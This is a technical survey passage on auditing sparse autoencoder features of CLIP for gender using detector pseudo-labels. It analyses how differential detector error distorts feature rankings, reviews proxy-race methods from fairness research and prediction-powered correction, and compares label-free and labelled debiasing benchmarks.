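Inspection often shows that a feature is narrower than the attribute or also responds to something else. Shi and colleagues changed their selected features one at a time and saw changes in short hair, moustaches and head pose. One feature for side poses appeared on the lists for both age and gender, and they suggest this is because the model had learned to link side poses with older men. An and colleagues found a "female" feature in an SAE trained on CelebA that also responded to hairstyle. Whether such features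 belong on the list depends on the audit. A moustache feature is a poor measure of gender in general, but a hiring model could still use it to tell men from women.

Language models can do some of this work. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet five passages that activated each feature most strongly and five words the feature made more likely, then asked it to score the feature's relation to each concept from 0 to 4. The judge often gave related features a 0, so the researchers kept every feature that scored 1 or more. They also labelled 60 examples by hand to refine the prompt. The judge's Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, was 0.58 for profession but only 0.44 for gender. That is good enough to shorten a list of several hundred features, but an auditor should still read the examples for any feature the conclusions depend on.

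## Statistical theory of errors in the scores

The effect of a detector's mistakes on a ranking depends on which people it mislabels. If the mistakes are random, they weaken every feature's association with gender by the same factor, so the order of the features doesn't change. But a detector that mislabels short-haired women and long-haired men moves hair features up the ranking, and a larger sample doesn't correct this.

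Write $A=1$ for women and $A=0$ for men, $\hat A$ for the pseudo-label, and $F$ for a feature's activation. The detector's sensitivity, $se$, is the share of women it labels as women, and its specificity, $sp$, is the share of men it labels as men. The average pseudo-label is then $se$ among women and $1-sp$ among men, a gap of $se+sp-1$. The law of total covariance splits the covariance of feature and pseudo-label into a part that comes from differences between women and men and a part that arises within each group:

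$$\mathrm{Cov}(F,\hat A)=(se+sp-1)\,\mathrm{Cov}(F,A)+\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(F,\hat A\mid A)\big].$$

The within-group term is positive if, among people of the same gender, the feature activates more strongly for those the detector labels as women.

### Errors unrelated to the feature

Suppose that the detector's errors have nothing to do with the feature once gender is fixed. The within-group term is then zero, which leaves

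$$\mathrm{Cov}(F,\hat A)=(se+sp-1)\,\mathrm{Cov}(F,A).$$

The factor $se+sp-1$ depends only on the detector, so it is the same for every feature. With unlimited data, ranking features by covariance with the pseudo-label would give the same order as ranking them by covariance with true gender, as long as the detector does better than chance. (Below chance, the factor is negative and every sign flips.) Ranking by correlation also preserves the order, because a feature's correlation with the pseudo-label is its correlation with gender times the detector's correlation with gender. The order is also preserved for differences in average activation and for Stylist's Wasserstein distance. This guarantee does not extend to the 90% rule of DeBiasLens. An auditor who uses continuous scores instead of pseudo-labels gets the same result, with the gap between the two groups' average scores in place of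 $se+sp-1$.

Because the detector makes errors, the auditor needs a larger sample. With equal numbers of women and men and a detector that is right on 90% of each, every correlation shrinks to 0.8 of its true size, and the auditor needs about 1.6 times as many photographs for the same relative precision. A detector that is right on 70% of each shrinks correlations to 0.4 of their true size, and the auditor needs about six times as many. A million unlabelled photographs is enough in either case.

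### Errors that follow a cue

Differential error depends on something other than the true attribute, and a feature may encode that same thing. Suppose half the people in the photographs are women, 80% of the women and 10% of the men have long hair, and the detector labels everyone with long hair as a woman. In every 100 photographs:

| | Long hair (labelled "woman") | Short hair (labelled "man") |
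|---|---|---|
| Women | 40 | 10 |
| Men | 5 | 45 |

The detector's pseudo-labels are correct 85% of the time. A feature that fires for all women and nobody else correlates at 0.70 with these pseudo-labels, while a feature that fires only on long hair correlates at 1.00. With the true labels, the gender feature correlates at 1.00 and the hair feature at 0.70.

In the equation, imperfect sensitivity and specificity shrink the hair feature's covariance with gender from 0.175 to 0.1225, but the within-group term adds 0.125, because the detector's label matches hair length exactly among both women and men. The total is 0.2475. The gender feature doesn't vary within a gender, so its within-group term is zero and its covariance shrinks from 0.25 to 0.175. The hair feature therefore wrongly ranks above the gender feature, and more photographs would only make the auditor more confident in that ranking.

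Suppose a detector judges gender correctly on most photographs but relies on hair length for a random share of them, which is more realistic than relying on hair for all of them. The gender and hair features score equally when that share is half, which makes the detector 92.5% accurate. Real gender features are also imperfect. If the gender feature has a correlation of only 0.80 with true gender, and the rest of its variation is noise, the hair feature scores higher once the detector's accuracy drops below about 97.3%. Even a highly accurate detector can therefore give the wrong feature the higher score when its errors share a cause.

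The auditor can't detect the problem from the correlations alone. The theorem that Zhao and colleagues use to bound a classifier's unfairness also gives the range of true correlations consistent with an observed one. If the detector has a correlation of 0.70 with gender and a feature has a correlation of 0.70 with the detector, the feature's correlation with gender can be anywhere from −0.02 to 1.00. If both correlations are 0.90, the range is 0.62 to 1.00.

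Hair length is a realistic source of error. Jung, Yu and colleagues (*Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, 2024) edited CelebA photographs to change traits like facial hair and jawline, then tested blond-hair classifiers on pairs of original and edited images. Training a classifier to treat both versions alike cut the share of pairs with different predictions from 10.3% to 2.5%, but the gap in error rates between men and women on the original photographs rose from 47 to 51 percentage points. They attribute this to traits like hair length, which are correlated with visible sex characteristics but not caused by them.

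### Why detector errors tend to be differential

When CLIP supplies both the features and the scores, the harmless case can't hold for every feature. The SAE rebuilds the photograph's vector from its features, so the photograph's similarity $s$ to a prompt $t$ is a weighted sum of activations $a_j$, plus a constant and a reconstruction error $\varepsilon$:

$$s=\sum_j (d_j\cdot t)\,a_j+\text{constant}+\varepsilon.$$

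Taking the covariance of both sides with $s$, among women only, gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(s\mid A=1)=\sum_j (d_j\cdot t)\,\mathrm{Cov}(a_j,s\mid A=1)+\mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon,s\mid A=1).$$

The left side is positive because CLIP scores some images of women as closer to "a photo of a woman" than others. Unless reconstruction error accounts for all of that variation, some features must rise or fall with the score among women, which the harmless case rules out. For a given covariance, features whose decoder directions point towards the prompt contribute most, and DIAL's cosine factor also favours them.

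A separate face classifier doesn't read CLIP's vectors, so its design need not tie its errors to CLIP's features. But it probably learned from photographs in which long hair was a good predictor of the annotators' labels, and CLIP's training pictures contain the same pattern. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists shared training data, overlapping inputs and a shared foundation model as reasons for different models to make the same errors. An auditor who replaces CLIP with a face classifier may have removed only the shared foundation model. Audits of real detectors' errors can test how much the detectors rely on cues such as hair length.

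### Rare groups

A detector with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity produces mostly false positives when the group it detects is a small share of the data. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 photographed people are over 80. The detector flags 1,900 of them, but it also flags 4,900 of the 98,000 younger people, so only 28% of the people it flags are over 80.

If the detector's errors are random, they don't change the order of the features. They do shrink the difference in average activation between the two groups to 28% of its true size and correlations to half, so the auditor needs about four times as many photographs as with true labels. In a balanced sample, the same detector would shrink correlations only to 90% of their true size.

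Differential error does far more damage here. If the 4,900 younger people wrongly labelled as over 80 all have bleached hair and nobody else does, a feature for bleached hair correlates at 0.84 with the pseudo-label, while a perfect feature for being over 80 correlates at 0.50. The bleached-hair feature's correlation with actually being over 80 is slightly negative, and the detector is still right 95% of the time. This example is deliberately extreme, but false positives outnumber true ones by more than two to one, so any trait the false positives share can easily dominate the ranking.

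Inspection also becomes less reliable, because an auditor who looks through the photographs the detector marked positive to judge what a feature responds to will mostly see people without the sensitive attribute.

### Fairness research on unobserved attributes

Statisticians and fairness researchers encountered this problem in lending. American regulators estimated borrowers' race from surname and address with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), then compared how lenders treated the estimated groups. One such analysis supported a $98 million fine against a car-loan company. These studies measure the difference in average outcome between groups, so an auditor can apply their results to SAEs by replacing the loan decision with a feature's activation.

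*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains why estimated race tends to exaggerate disparities. Its simplest example has the same structure as the hair case. A lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. The rich neighbourhood is home to 70% of the advantaged group and 30% of the disadvantaged group, so the true gap in approval is 40 percentage points. If the auditor guesses race from neighbourhood, the estimated gap is 100 points, because the guess and the decision both depend on neighbourhood.

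Chen and colleagues also tested real data from about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 with self-reported race. Guessing race from location and keeping only guesses above a confidence threshold overstated the gaps in approval between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of unclassified applicants from 6.5% to 63% and tended to make the overstatement worse. An auditor who drops photographs with uncertain scores may therefore strengthen the bias towards stereotypes. Chen and colleagues don't recommend low thresholds either, because the error was smaller with a low threshold only because two opposite biases happened to offset each other.

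They instead weight each person by the estimated probability of belonging to each group. The resulting estimate is unbiased if the outcome and the attribute are independent given the information used to estimate that probability. For SAEs this condition looks easy to meet, because a feature's activation is computed only from the photograph's vector $x$. If the detector returned the true probability $p(x)=P(A=1\mid x)$, the covariance of any feature with $p(x)$ would equal its covariance with gender, and the auditor would need no labels.

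For the scores to be correct, the detector's probabilities must be right given all the information in the features, which is a stronger condition than ordinary calibration. For example, the hair-based detector might report an 89% probability of being a woman for people with long hair and 18% for people with short hair. If those are the correct shares of women, the detector is perfectly calibrated on its own input. Weighting by these probabilities gives the hair feature its true difference between women and men, 0.70. But the gender feature gets 0.49 instead of 1.00, because the detector ignores the facial information that this feature picks up. CLIP's softmax outputs are not guaranteed to meet the stronger condition.

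*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) also warns that calibrated probabilities are generally not enough, and proposes another assumption, that surname gives no further information about the outcome once we know a person's race, location and other recorded characteristics. This assumption allows race to affect the outcome directly. *ℓBISG* (2026) considers it often more credible than the assumption behind weighting. It can still fail, and *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) suggests that such a failure caused the bias in an earlier simulation of a similar method. For photographs, the equivalent of a surname would be a clue to gender from outside the picture, such as a first name in the caption. But first names also hint at age and ethnicity, so the auditor would have to account for those.

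Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, study the case where one dataset has outcomes and proxies and another has proxies and true attributes. They prove that, without unrealistically strong conditions, these datasets don't determine the disparity, however large both are. They instead compute the range of disparities that fit the data. In the hair example, an auditor who knows the detector's error rates can conclude that the hair feature's firing rate is 70 percentage points higher for women than for men. For the perfect gender feature, the data allow any difference from 40 to 100 points, so the auditor can't tell which feature has the larger difference.

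#### The case for weak proxies

Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* that three weak detectors can replace labels. They prefer weak detectors because accurate guesses about individuals invade privacy. Each detector must do better than chance, and the three detectors' errors must be independent given the true attribute.

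The method estimates the detectors' error rates from how often each pattern of votes occurs. Three detectors of a two-valued attribute can produce eight patterns, and seven of their frequencies are independent. This matches the number of unknowns, which are three sensitivities, three specificities and the share of women. Solving the equations gives the error rates, which the auditor can use to correct the disparity. Zhu and colleagues can do this separately for each output of the model under audit, which removes the harmless case's assumption that error rates are the same for every output but requires the three detectors to be independent within each output.

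The correction was tested on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, with three classifiers that guess race from names and average 69% accuracy. Uncorrected estimates of the gap in predicted reoffending missed the true value by 41% to 51%, depending on the model. A simpler version of the correction, with one set of error rates for the whole dataset, reduced the error to between 11% and 31%. The version with separate error rates did worse, which the paper attributes to violations of the independence requirement.

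On CelebA, when the gender detector was only 58% accurate, the method cut the error from 78% to 9% or 20%, depending on the version. But only one of the three detectors in that experiment was real, and the researchers flipped its labels at random. They simulated the other two. The experiment shows that the algebra works when its assumptions hold, but it doesn't test the effect of cues shared between detectors.

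The method would fail if all three detectors followed hair length. They would agree on every photograph, so the equations would have a solution in which all three are perfect and 45% of the people are women, and the correction would change nothing.

Zhu and colleagues sensibly recommend detectors trained on different data, but this may not be enough. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two language models often give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models agree more. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) examined linear probes as well as outputs. Errors were positively correlated in all 498 combinations of two models and a dataset with one type of probe, and in 89% with another. Choosing models from different families barely reduced the shared error. Neither study tested gender detectors on photographs, but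 their results make independent errors a poor default assumption.

#### Later evidence on disparities and bounds

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, measured shrinkage and differential error separately. They linked 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who had reported their race, to average car insurance premiums for their ZIP code, age and gender. Then they guessed each voter's race from name and address. The second column below shows how misclassification alone would change the true gaps, without any further link between the errors and premiums.

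| Premium gap relative to white voters | Reported race | Misclassification alone | Guessed race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |

For Black voters, misclassification alone would have cut the gap by about a third. Differential error then doubled it, because guessed race and premiums both depend on neighbourhood. The largest gap was for Hispanic voters under reported race but for Black voters under guessed race. Even after adjusting for age, gender and local income, poverty and unemployment, the Black–white gap was 2.27 under guessed race, compared with 1.74 under reported race. An auditor who corrects for a few known cues, such as hair length, may likewise miss others.

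In *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025) derive worst-case limits from the proxy's error rate without assuming independence. They apply these limits to a model's prediction errors within groups, but a similar argument works for features. If activations lie between 0 and 1, replacing true labels with pseudo-labels can't change a covariance by more than the detector's error rate. With a 5% error rate and equal numbers of women and men, the covariance can reach 0.25 and change by at most 0.05, so a feature with a clear lead keeps it. For a group that makes up 2% of the sample, the covariance can't exceed 0.02, so a limit of 0.05 is useless.

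Removing features until the pseudo-labels are unpredictable may also fail to remove the attribute itself. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) gives examples in which a model's output is independent of the best possible guess of an attribute but still depends on the attribute. If the pseudo-labels for gender are based on hair length, for example, an auditor may remove hair length and leave much of gender in place.

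### Correcting the ranking with a small labelled sample

The most dependable repair is to label a few photographs. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine a large set of machine predictions with a small set of true labels. Their method calculates the quantity of interest from the predictions, uses the labelled examples to estimate how far the predictions push it off, and subtracts that bias. For feature $j$ with average activation $\mu_j$, the corrected covariance is

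$$\hat\theta_j=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(F_{ij}-\mu_j)\hat A_i-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_{ij}-\mu_j)(\hat A_i-A_i),$$

where the first sum runs over the $N$ unlabelled photographs and the second over the $n$ labelled ones. The average $\mu_j$ needs no labels, and a million photographs fix it almost exactly.

Suppose the auditor labels 100 photographs and the sample has exactly the same mix as the hair example. Only the 15 people the detector misclassified contribute to the correction. For the hair feature, each of the ten short-haired women adds 0.45 to the second sum and each of the five long-haired men adds 0.55, for an average of 0.0725 per photograph. For the gender feature, each of the 15 contributes −0.5.

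| | Hair feature | Gender feature |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance with pseudo-label | 0.2475 | 0.175 |
| Estimated bias | 0.0725 | −0.075 |
| Corrected covariance | 0.175 | 0.25 |
| Corrected correlation | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The gender feature is back on top. An approximate 95% confidence interval for each corrected covariance is

$$\hat\theta_j\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}{n}+\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{prediction}}}{N}},$$

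where $\hat\sigma^2_{\text{error}}$ is the variance of the terms in the second sum and $\hat\sigma^2_{\text{prediction}}$ that of the terms in the first. With 100 labels, both intervals reach about 0.035 either side, just enough to keep the two features apart. The same 100 labels correct every feature in the SAE, since each label belongs to a photograph and not to a feature. With thousands of features, however, many of these separate intervals will miss by chance.

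The method allows for any cause of detector error, but it assumes that the labelled photographs are a random draw from the same collection, or that the auditor can reweight them to match it, and that the detector was not trained on them. Labelling only clear portraits would break the first condition. The labels must also record the kind of gender the audit is about, because the method corrects the scores towards whatever the annotators recorded.

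In the hair example, the pseudo-labels add almost nothing to the 100 labelled photographs. An ordinary covariance from those photographs alone is as precise for the hair feature as an estimate that also uses the pseudo-labels, and far more precise for the perfect gender feature. Pseudo-labels help most when the detector is accurate and the feature is only weakly related to gender. If the detector is right 97% of the time and its errors are unrelated to the feature, each labelled photograph gives as much precision as about eight would without pseudo-labels. At 85% accuracy, where the detector needs more correction, that number falls below two.

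*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) reduces the influence of poor predictions by multiplying their contribution by a factor $\lambda$ estimated from the data. Setting $\lambda=1$ gives the method above, and setting $\lambda=0$ ignores the detector. The paper shows that, with enough labels, the result is at least as precise as an estimate from the labels alone.

The guarantee weakens when labels are scarce, because the auditor has to estimate $\lambda$ from the same few labelled photographs. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed data with $n$ labels, predictions help only if the labelled quantity and its predicted version have a correlation above $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, which is about 0.10 for 100 labels and 0.35 for ten. Using the same labels to choose $\lambda$ and to estimate the result also tends to make confidence intervals too narrow.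 Choosing $\lambda$ on one half of the labels and estimating the result on the other, then swapping the halves, fixes the intervals but raises the required correlation to about 0.14 for 100 labels.

*Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) proposes a different estimator for datasets where only a tiny fraction of people have labels. The estimator fills in the missing labels with recalibrated predictions and uses other recorded variables to improve them.

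All of these methods still require many labels for rare groups. A random sample of 500 photographs contains about ten people from a group with 2% prevalence, too few to show what the detector misses. The auditor can label more of the photographs that the detector flags and reweight them, but finding the members the detector misses still means labelling many people outside the group. For attributes such as sexual orientation or religion, annotators can't tell the true value from a photograph, so the auditor would have to ask the people themselves.

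## A direct test of label-free selection against labelled selection

Bărbălau and colleagues ranked the features of one SAE by CLIP scores and by human gender labels, removed the top features on each list, and measured how evenly CLIP then retrieved men and women. With their preferred removal method, using the labelled rankings made retrieval fairer than with unmodified CLIP, while using the CLIP-score ranking made it less fair. But the CLIP-score ranking differed from the labelled ones in both its ranking rule and the source of its labels, so we can't tell which difference caused it to fail.

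### Design

Bărbălau and colleagues used CLIP ViT-B/16 with the 16,384-feature SAE described earlier. They ranked the features once without labels, by correlation with CLIP scores, and twice with labels, using a linear probe for one ranking and Stylist for the other. They kept the top 16 features from each ranking.

The test follows the protocol in *BendVLM* (Gerych, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a method for removing bias from CLIP's text queries. Half of each dataset is a reference set, where methods may use gender labels. This gives the labelled rankings access to tens of thousands of labels, far more than most auditors could collect. The other half is divided into five folds for testing, and CLIP retrieves 500 photographs for each query.

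The CelebA queries are "a photo of a celebrity with blond hair" and the same phrase with black, brown or gray hair. Because CelebA has hair-colour labels, the researchers could check whether CLIP still recognised hair colour after the removal. They measured this with worst-group ROC-AUC, here the lower of the scores for men and women, where 0.5 is chance. FairFace has no such labels, so its results cover only the gender balance. Bărbălau and colleagues compare their FairFace results with figures that Gerych and colleagues obtained for negative words such as "delinquent" and "terrorist", so they presumably used those words in their queries too.

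### Three ways to remove a feature

Masked reconstruction is the conventional method. It subtracts what the selected features $S$ contribute to the SAE's reconstruction:

$$x'=x-\hat z_S D_S.$$

If none of the 16 features fires on a photograph, its vector stays the same.

Projection removes directions from every photograph, whether or not the features fire. With the encoder weights of the selected features as the columns of $E_S$, the new vector is

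$$x'=x\left(I-E_S(E_S^\top E_S)^{-1}E_S^\top\right).$$

This removes up to 16 of the vector's 512 dimensions. Each selected feature then has the same preactivation on every photograph, so those 16 preactivations no longer contain any information about gender. The researchers also tried the same projection with decoder directions.

Interpolation combines the 16 features into one axis before projecting. A linear classifier learns from gender labels how to weight the 16 preactivations, and its weights $w$ give a single direction $u=E_Sw$. Only that direction is then removed:

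$$x'=x-\frac{x\cdot u}{u\cdot u}\,u.$$

This step addresses the "human + male" problem. Suppose one feature's encoder weight is $h+g$ and another's is $h-g$, where $h$ stands for human traits in general, hair included, and $g$ for gender. Projecting out both weights removes $h$ as well as $g$, because the two weights span both directions. A classifier that gives them coefficients of 1 and −1 produces $u=2g$, and projecting out $u$ leaves $h$ intact. Bărbălau and colleagues offer this explanation for the loss of hair-colour information when they project out all 16 weights.

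### Results with encoder projection

Without interpolation, encoder projection gave the following results. Lower KL divergence is fairer, and higher AUC is better.

| Features removed | CelebA, KL | CelebA, hair-colour AUC | FairFace, KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.114 | 0.755 | 0.130 |
| Top 16 by CLIP scores | 0.165 | 0.744 | 0.346 |
| Top 16 by labelled probe | 0.056 | 0.632 | 0.042 |
| Top 16 by labelled Stylist | 0.035 | 0.629 | 0.048 |

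On FairFace, unmodified CLIP had a MaxSkew of 0.334, which means that on a typical query the over-represented gender had about 40% more than its share of the retrieved photographs. Removing the features selected by CLIP scores raised this excess to 75%, while removing those selected by the labelled probe cut it to 22%.

Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the FairFace failure. The reported uncertainty is about 0.003 for unmodified CLIP and 0.006 for Stylist, while CLIP-score selection raised the KL divergence by 0.216. The difference between the two labelled rankings is too small to mean much.

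The CelebA failure is less certain. For the same model and hair-colour queries, the KL divergence of unmodified CLIP is 0.114 here, 0.140 in Gerych and colleagues' work and 0.179 in Guimard and colleagues' work. These differences between set-ups are as large as the harm from CLIP-score selection, 0.051. All the rows in the table share one set-up, so comparing them is still fair, but different photographs or prompt wording might change the size of the harm.

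### Fairer retrieval or worse retrieval?

The labelled rankings greatly worsened hair-colour recognition. Some of Stylist's improvement in KL divergence, from 0.114 to 0.035, may therefore come from CLIP retrieving people with the wrong hair colour. A search that ignored the query and returned 500 photographs at random would have a divergence of only about 0.001, because its results would have nearly the same gender mix as the dataset. FairFace has no hair-colour labels, so nobody can check how much of the improvement there has this cause.

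Losing dimensions doesn't explain the damage by itself, because CLIP-score selection also removed 16 directions and hair-colour AUC fell only from 0.755 to 0.744. The labelled rankings evidently picked features that matter more for hair colour, as the "human + male" account predicts.

Interpolation makes the comparison cleaner because it brings hair-colour AUC back to between 0.751 and 0.753 for all three selections. The KL divergence is then 0.123 for features selected by CLIP scores, 0.104 for the labelled probe and 0.079 for Stylist. Labelled selection still does better, but by much less than before, and label-free selection is still slightly worse than no treatment.

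Bărbălau and colleagues also tested a concept activation vector, which is the weight vector of a linear classifier trained directly on CLIP's image vectors, without an SAE. The classifier used the same gender labels, but removing the vector raised the KL divergence to 0.146, so human labels don't guarantee an improvement either. They argue that an unrestricted classifier can use anything that correlates with gender, while one restricted to 16 well-chosen features can use only what those features encode. On that argument, even the features selected by CLIP scores helped a little, since removing an axis built from them did less harm than removing the concept activation vector.

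### A different removal method changes the order

CLIP-score selection looks much better with other ways of removing features. These are the remaining CelebA results, with the KL divergence first and hair-colour AUC second:

| Removal method | CLIP scores | Labelled probe | Labelled Stylist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked reconstruction | 0.101 / 0.748 | 0.260 / 0.521 | 0.061 / 0.528 |
| Decoder projection | 0.096 / 0.750 | 0.083 / 0.655 | 0.067 / 0.652 |
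| Encoder axis (interpolation) | 0.123 / 0.753 | 0.104 / 0.751 | 0.079 / 0.752 |
| Decoder axis (interpolation) | 0.130 / 0.756 | 0.103 / 0.753 | 0.099 / 0.752 |

With masked reconstruction, the label-free ranking beat the labelled probe on both measures. Using the probe's features left CLIP close to chance at recognising hair colour for the worse-off gender and made retrieval more than twice as skewed as it was without treatment. Stylist reached a lower KL divergence than CLIP scores but destroyed most of the hair-colour information.

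CLIP scores with masked reconstruction have the second-best MaxSkew of all the CelebA combinations, at 0.237. Stylist with plain encoder projection is best, at 0.235, while the full method that Bărbălau and colleagues recommend, Stylist with an interpolated encoder axis, scores 0.261. The paper's headline improvement over conventional SAE use, a factor of up to 3.2, appears to compare the full method's KL divergence of 0.079 with the labelled probe's 0.260 under masked reconstruction. Replacing the labelled probe with CLIP scores in that comparison reduces the factor to 1.3.

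The ranking rules may explain the reversal. Correlation can select features that rarely fire, so subtracting their contribution changes little. Stylist and the probe can favour features with large or near-constant activations, and subtracting those removes a large part of the vector. If this is right, CLIP-score selection did well under masked reconstruction mostly because it changed CLIP's vectors less. Measuring how often each selected feature fires and how far each removal moves the photographs' vectors would test this explanation.

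### Can removal test a ranking?

KL divergence can rise even when the removed features are related to gender. For any query, the difference between women's and men's average similarity is the sum of the contributions from the removed directions and from the rest of the vector. Suppose the difference is 0.01 in favour of women, with 0.02 coming from the rest of the vector and −0.01 from the removed directions. Removing those directions doubles the difference to 0.02, even if they encode gender perfectly.

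Gerych and colleagues prove that making a query orthogonal to a gender direction does not, in general, make it equally similar to photographs of men and women who fit the query. In their illustration, the query for "doctor" starts with a similarity gap of 0.10 between men and women, and projection only halves it. They close the remaining gap by using labelled photographs to adjust the query until its average similarities to the two groups are equal.

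Their tests of an older method, Orth-Proj, suggest that text prompts may be part of the problem on FairFace. Orth-Proj removes the directions of prompts such as "a photo of a man" from the query, without using an SAE or any labelled photographs. This is nearly equivalent to removing the same directions from the photographs, since $(xP)\cdot t=x\cdot(Pt)$ for any projection $P$. The only difference is a rescaling of each photograph's similarity. On FairFace with CLIP ViT-B/16, Orth-Proj raised the KL divergence for gender from 0.133 to 0.340, almost the same value as CLIP-score selection gave. With the larger CLIP ViT-L/14, it lowered the divergence from 0.094 to 0.033.

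So directions taken from gender prompts can fail badly on one CLIP model and work well on another, and Bărbălau and colleagues tested their label-free ranking only on the model where they fail. That explanation doesn't hold for CelebA, where Orth-Proj cut the KL divergence for hair-colour queries on ViT-B/16 from 0.140 to 0.071, while CLIP-score selection with encoder projection raised it.

A more direct test of a ranking would use held-out labels to measure how well each selected feature separates women from men. It would also test whether a feature separates long-haired from short-haired people of the same gender, which retrieval scores can't show.

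### Narrow scope

The experiment covers one binary attribute, one detector and one CLIP model. It also fixes the list at 16 features, though the best length may differ between ranking rules. When Smeu and colleagues used Stylist for its original purpose, recognising new kinds of object, the best share of features to keep ranged from 5% to 100% across datasets and recognition methods. The CLIP-score ranking might have useful gender features at positions 17 to 50, or only in the first five.

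The researchers also did not address whether removing gender worsens other biases, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Gerych and colleagues found that removing gender with Orth-Proj, a calibrated version of Orth-Proj, or their own full method made FairFace retrieval more skewed by race.

A later version of the paper by Bărbălau and colleagues applies the encoder approach to Meta's language model Llama-3 8B Instruct. It reports substantially less aggressiveness and sycophancy, with gains of up to 3.6 times over masked reconstruction. Both are behaviours of the model, so the results provide little evidence about finding features for people's gender or race.

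### The missing control

Bărbălau and colleagues changed two things at once when they moved from CLIP scores to labels:

| | Correlation | Linear probe | Stylist |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP scores or pseudo-labels | Tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Human labels | Not tested | Tested | Tested |

The most useful missing experiment is to run Stylist on pseudo-labels, replacing the human labels on the reference photographs with CLIP's classifications and leaving everything else unchanged. Gerych and colleagues had already noted that CLIP's zero-shot gender predictions could supply the reference labels in practice, so this control would have needed no new data and very little computing.

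If Stylist on pseudo-labels came close to 0.035 on CelebA and 0.048 on FairFace, the correlation rule would probably be the problem, and an auditor could fix it by switching rules. If it did about as badly as CLIP-score correlation, the problem would more likely be CLIP's predictions. Correlating the features with human labels would test the same question by keeping the correlation rule and replacing CLIP's predictions.

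The form of the score is a third possible explanation, because the correlation rule used similarity to single prompts, while zero-shot classification compares similarities to two prompts. Running Stylist on pseudo-labels would therefore change both the rule and the score. Separating their effects would also require running correlation on the difference between the two similarities.

Interpolation needs its own control because it uses gender labels, so none of the interpolated results in the CLIP-score column is label-free. Fitting the axis to pseudo-labels would make the whole procedure label-free, but CLIP's errors could then affect the axis as well as the selection.

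Some evidence suggests that label-free selection need not backfire. Guimard and colleagues also tested SEM, which selects features from text prompts alone, on CLIP ViT-B/16 with a 16,384-feature SAE. On CelebA, the KL divergence fell from 0.179 to 0.172 for hair-colour queries and from 0.314 to 0.240 for stereotypes. They trained their SAE on captions and edited the queries instead of the photographs, so we can't attribute the better outcome to the ranking rule alone.

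## Benchmarks of debiasing without attribute labels

SEM is one of several methods that select SAE features with few or no attribute labels and then edit a model to make it fairer. Their developers measure how evenly the edited model treats people in classification, retrieval or generation, and nearly all report improvements. These benchmarks score the whole procedure, and ranking the features is only one step in it. Ablations, in which researchers change one step and keep the rest, are therefore the most informative results for an auditor who needs the ranking itself.

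The methods differ in where they get attribute information, what they edit and who judges the result. One competing method in the table below, *Debias Anything* (d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi, 2026), steers image generators with text prompts and does not use an SAE.

| Method | Attribute information | What it edits | Who judges the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL | CLIP's match to prompts | Photographs suspected of bias | Human annotators |
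| DIAL+ | None | Photographs suspected of bias | Human annotators |
| SEM | Prompts written by a language model | Queries and class prompts | Human annotators |
| DeBiasLens | Human labels | Photographs, queries or both | Human annotators |
| DiffLens | Classifier predictions or prompt words | Activity inside an image generator | A classifier |
| Debias Anything | Text prompts | Each step of image generation | Classifiers |

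### DIAL

CelebA is the most relevant of DIAL's benchmarks, because the unwanted cue there is gender. CLIP has to decide whether a celebrity has blond or dark hair. Yalavarthi and colleagues also tested birds photographed against land or water (Waterbirds), satellite images (FMOW), skin lesions (ISIC) and chest X-rays (COVID-19). They compared DIAL with TIE, a 2025 method without an SAE that shifts each image's vector along a direction taken from text prompts. TIE normally needs a label for the unwanted attribute of every image, but it also has a label-free version. These are the worst-group accuracies, in per cent:

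| | Unmodified | DIAL | DIAL+ | TIE with labels | TIE without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ViT-B/32 | 78.9 | 83.5 | 83.4 | 82.6 | 82.6 |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 73.4 | 85.2 | 85.2 | 84.6 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | 41.4 | 52.8 | 42.3 | 71.4 | 61.2 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 31.9 | 68.7 | 69.2 | 78.8 | 61.6 |
| FMOW | 18.1 | 19.9 | 19.2 | 20.2 | 19.8 |
| ISIC | 42.2 | 68.4 | 65.5 | 65.9 | 61.1 |
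| COVID-19 | 44.8 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 52.2 | 50.2 |

On CelebA, DIAL beat a method that had the true gender labels, and average accuracy also rose, from 81.2% to 86.9% on the larger model. DIAL also raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA with three other image-text models, by 1.6 to 6.0 points. The COVID-19 result is very weak evidence, because its percentages are consistent with a worst group of 29 X-rays, of which DIAL would have classified 14 correctly instead of 13.

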